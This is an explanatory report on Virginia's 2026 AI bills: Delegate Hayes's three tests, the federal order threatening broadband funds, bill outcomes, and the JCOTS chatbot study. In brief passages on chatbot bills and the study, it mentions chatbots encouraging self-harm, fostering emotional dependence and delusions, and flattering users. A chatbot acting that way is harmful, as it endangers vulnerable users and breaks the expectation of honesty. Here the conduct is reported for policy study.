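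Budget negotiators provided $25,000 for the work, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). This is a small sum for such a broad set of questions. Meeting papers filed under JCOTS's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026) show that in May, staff were arranging a contract with a university to support the research. JCOTS planned its last meeting of the year for November 4, three days after the deadline.

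It is unclear whether JCOTS met the deadline or what it recommended. The Virginia General Assembly's reports site still listed the study as pending in August, and no published report has turned up since.

In October, a state watchdog concluded that VITA was falling short in its oversight of AI, with unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk, according to *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Dean Mirshahi, 2026). The finding bears on whether VITA could run a licensing scheme, because under HB 797 the agency would have judged other organizations' methods for assessing risk.

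## Which AI bills his committee advanced in 2026

HB 797 was one of the few AI bills that Hayes's technology committee approved in 2026. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, a bill tracker, lists 29 AI bills for the session. The legislature dropped most of them or put them off until 2027, and many got no further than Hayes's committee.

### The three tests

In February, Hayes told VPM News that an AI bill had to pass three tests before it could advance:

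- It could not conflict with the Consumer Data Protection Act, the privacy law he had carried in 2021.
- It could not have a significant effect on the state budget.
- It could not clash with President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025, which threatened the broadband money of states with "onerous" AI laws.

Cardinal News (2026) reports a slightly less strict version of the second test, in which a bill could cost money if the state budget provided for it. The sponsor of such a bill would have needed to secure a budget item as well as the votes to pass it.

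The three tests cover whether a bill might disrupt an existing law, the budget or a federal grant. None of them measures whether the bill would protect anyone, so the results don't show whether a bill is useful or well designed.

### How the federal order works

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but papers for the May 2026 meeting of JCOTS describe how this one tries to make AI laws costly for states to pass. The Justice Department set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to review those laws and withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it judged onerous. Two other federal agencies were to work on national policies that might override state rules.

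The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service. The order targets only "non-deployment funds", what a state has left after paying for internet connections. Virginia could use this money for other purposes, such as cell service in areas without a signal.

Reports differ on how much Virginia could lose, probably because the figures cover different things. The state's whole allocation is close to $1.5 billion, according to federal documents reported by VPM News. Hayes used that total in May, when he said in WMRA's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) that $1.48 billion was at stake. At a hearing on February 23, however, he said "over $800 million". The smaller figure is probably the money left after paying for the connections, which would then cost less than $700 million.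 That smaller figure is the better measure of the risk, though Virginia could lose the money only to the extent that federal law allowed the government to withhold it.

Legislators also had to guess which laws the Commerce Department would object to. Its review was due on March 11, after Hayes's committee had put off the main bills, and JCOTS still listed the review as delayed in May. The only state law the order named as an example was Colorado's act on AI systems that make important decisions about people.

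Under the order, the administration would not ask Congress to override state laws on child safety, data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. But these exceptions applied to what the administration would propose to Congress, and they did not clearly protect a state's broadband money. On February 12, the White House wrote to Utah legislators that a Republican-led bill was "unfixable", although it included child protection. The bill died without a floor vote.

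### What happened to the bills

Virginia's committees continued several of the best-known bills instead of voting them down:

| Bill | Chief patron | Subject | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 635 | Maldonado | Companion chatbots | Continued to 2027 | Federal order |
| SB 796 | Durant | Chatbots and minors | Continued to 2027 | Federal order |
| SB 586 | Salim | Health insurers' use of AI | Continued to 2027 | Broadband money |
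| HB 825 | Hayes | Ticket resale | Did not pass | The three tests, according to Hayes |
| HB 310 | Feggans | AI's effect on state jobs | Stalled in Appropriations | Probably cost |
| SB 394 | Pekarsky | AI in schools | Enacted | |
| HB 797 | Hayes | Independent checks of AI | Enacted as a study | Federal order, according to Hayes; probably also cost |

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado's HB 635 would have banned companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots could encourage self-harm, violence or drug use, among other things. The bill also went beyond child safety. It would have required chatbots to remind users of all ages that they were not human, and companies to publish safety test results. Maldonado thought the bill was fairly safe from the federal order because it dealt with child safety, but after the committee continued it, she blamed the order's "chilling effect".

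Senator Tara Durant, a Republican, sponsored SB 796, which was before the committee on March 2, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026). The bill would have required chatbot companies to look for signs of emotional dependence and report deaths and suicide attempts linked to their products. It would have allowed penalties of up to $50,000 per violation and lawsuits by injured users. JCOTS staff found no provisions specifically for minors, despite the bill's title, so the exception for child safety fit it poorly.

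The case for making an exception for Senator Saddam Azlan Salim's SB 586 was weaker because the bill would have regulated private companies. It would have required health insurers to disclose how they used AI to handle claims and barred them from relying on AI alone for decisions. Hayes's own 2025 bill on criminal justice had included a similar limit until the governor removed it. At the February 23 hearing, Hayes said Salim's bill was among those the committee should postpone because they might affect the federal money.

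It is unclear how large that risk was. In a presentation to JCOTS in May, after the session, the Transparency Coalition rated human oversight of insurers' treatment approvals as a low-to-medium risk under the order. The coalition is an advocacy group that promotes state AI bills, so it had an interest in persuading legislators to pass more of them.

Hayes said that the tests had also stopped his own bills, including HB 825, which would have limited the resale of concert tickets. He cited the three tests together, so it is unclear which one the ticket bill failed, or whether a committee defeated or continued it. Two of his other technology bills went to JCOTS for study. One would have required government websites to use official domains such as .gov, and the other dealt with misleading caller ID.

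The first test is the hardest to find an example of. The most likely one is Senator Schuyler VanValkenburg's SB 85, which would have amended the Consumer Data Protection Act to require social media platforms and AI companies to let users move their data to other services. The bill passed the Senate but failed in the House, and it went to JCOTS for study.

Approval by Hayes's committee was not enough for HB 310. According to WVTF's *Virginia legislators consider tracking how AI affects jobs at state agencies* (2026), Delegate Michael Feggans wanted state agencies to report how many jobs AI eliminated, changed or created. The technology committee proposed a substitute on February 2, the same day it approved HB 797, but the bill was still in the Appropriations Committee on February 18, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Act* (2026). Because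 HB 310 concerned the state's own workforce, cost is a likelier obstacle than the federal order.

The AI measures that passed mostly concerned education, research and help for consumers. Hayes's committee sent Senator Stella Pekarsky's SB 394, on AI guidance for schools, to the education committee without considering it, and the bill later became law. A similar House bill from Delegate Sam Rasoul also became law, but Rasoul said it fell far short of the mandate he wanted. The General Assembly also ordered a study of AI policies at Virginia's colleges and gave the state's consumer lawyers a role in fighting AI fraud. None of these measures put major new duties on AI developers.

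HB 797 fits Hayes's account least well. His committee approved the bill's licensing scheme less than two months after Trump's order, and the House passed the bill a week before the committee put off Salim's. The checks were voluntary by then, which may explain why Hayes thought the bill could pass the third test. In May, he told WMRA that he had turned it into a study because of the order. The order may well have contributed to that change, along with cost and doubts about VITA, but it had not stopped him from advancing the bill in February.

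### Caution and its critics

Hayes also raised an objection beyond the three tests, telling VPM News that many of the AI bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology". He said legislators needed to get that right first because "We're not in the business of passing ideas." VPM News does not quote him giving an example of such a bill, so his criticism is hard to assess from his remarks alone.

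Hayes also argued that Virginia could lead on technology without acting first. He said in May that the delay would let the state see which rules worked elsewhere. He still said that states needed to address harms from AI because the federal government had not yet offered a plan, and he compared the legislature's role to that of seat belts.

Several legislators thought this was too cautious. Pekarsky understood the concern about broadband, which had also stopped her bill requiring AI developers to disclose more about their systems. "I don't think we can legislate from a position of fear," she told VPM News. Durant objected that children might get dangerous advice from chatbots in the meantime.

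Salim told Cardinal News that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen". He did not believe his bill would have cost Virginia the money, and said the state could have sued if it had. He also argued that the administration was cutting Virginia's funding whatever the state did.

Maldonado questioned whether the order was constitutional. Mark Warner, a Democratic U.S. senator from Virginia who helped write the broadband program, called the threat a "gross overreach of federal power". Hayes replied that the committee had "heard the alarm" and must not endanger the state's funds. He did not defend the order's legality in these stories.

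Even if Virginia had won in court, it might have waited a long time for the broadband funding. Governor Abigail Spanberger's office shared the concern and said it was working with sponsors to take the threat into account. Maldonado also said the House was taking "a practical approach" after the White House's warning to Utah. In Louisiana, a Democratic senator withdrew an AI bill for the same reason.

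But Trump's order does not fully explain the delay, since Hayes's committee had also put off the 2024 bill on addictive feeds well before the order. Other states judged the risk differently. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed laws on chatbots, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), and several had focused on minors because of the order's exception for child safety.

### The chatbot study

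The committee put off both chatbot bills and Salim's insurance bill and recommended that JCOTS study them. In May, JCOTS listed eight bills for study, including the chatbot bills but not Salim's.

Kira Allmann of JCOTS presented her chatbot report on August 5. She found that both adults and minors had suffered serious harm linked to chatbots, including delusions, emotional dependence and suicide. But the evidence mostly showed correlation, and research on minors was limited. Allmann still recommended new legislation, partly because waiting for firm evidence had delayed action on social media and because companies' voluntary promises had done little.

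Allmann's report gives Hayes's technical objection some support. HB 635 focused on "companion" chatbots, but she argued that this category made little sense in law because people also turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support. Both bills also required a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot was not human. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, that many users already know this and that interrupting an emotional conversation can itself cause distress.

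Legislators could have fixed these problems by amending the bills, so the problems do not show that Virginia had to wait a year. Allmann's own conclusion was that the state should act while the evidence was still developing.

The report's options for a new bill include:

- procedures for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence
- a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals
- a reminder to take a break every two hours
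- default settings that limit flattery and do not allow romantic or sexual conversations
- parental controls and stricter privacy settings for minors' accounts
- risk assessments and reports of harmful incidents, filed with state health agencies

Most of these would protect adults as well as children. Allmann was wary of relying on age checks because they can require companies to collect more data about minors, and because adults are also vulnerable to these harms. She also warned that Virginia had no oversight agency with the technical expertise to carry out an AI law.

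JCOTS scheduled its next meeting for October 8. The following day, Thompson (2026) reported in *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots* that lawmakers had approved priorities for chatbot rules, focused on child safety, parental controls and mental health. Emphasizing children would also bring a bill closer to the exception in Trump's order.

### The October report and plans for 2027

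The shortage of expertise came up again on October 13, when the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's research and oversight body, received its staff's report on AI. JLARC had ordered the study on December 16, 2025, five days after Trump's order. JLARC's *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (2025) required staff to examine how state agencies and universities used AI, whether employees had the right skills, and how the state should oversee the technology. Staff also had to identify areas outside government that might need regulation.

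JLARC staff had already found problems with VITA's AI registry. By the end of October 2025, VITA had approved 90 of about 182 proposed uses, and agencies were frustrated with the system, according to *Virginia's artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (Virginia Mercury, 2025). The 2026 report also faulted VITA's oversight and called for more expertise, both to regulate the state's own use of AI and to write AI laws (Dickens, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government*, 2026).

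On the day JLARC received the report, Hayes said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027, according to Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*. His committee had already put bills off to the 2027 session, and in May he had promised new AI rules in time for 2027, with attention to young people's use of chatbots.

The politics had changed since February, however. Hayes now had a study that supported legislation and could draw on other states' laws. Governor Spanberger had also taken a tougher line. Her *Executive Order 22* (2026), issued in September, created an AI task force to respond to risks "being foisted on Virginians" by technology companies.

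Some obstacles remain. The 2027 session will be short, and a law requiring companies to file risk assessments could fail Hayes's budget test because it would need agency staff to review them. If he also keeps the broadband test, rules for minors' use of chatbots probably have a better chance than Salim's insurance bill.
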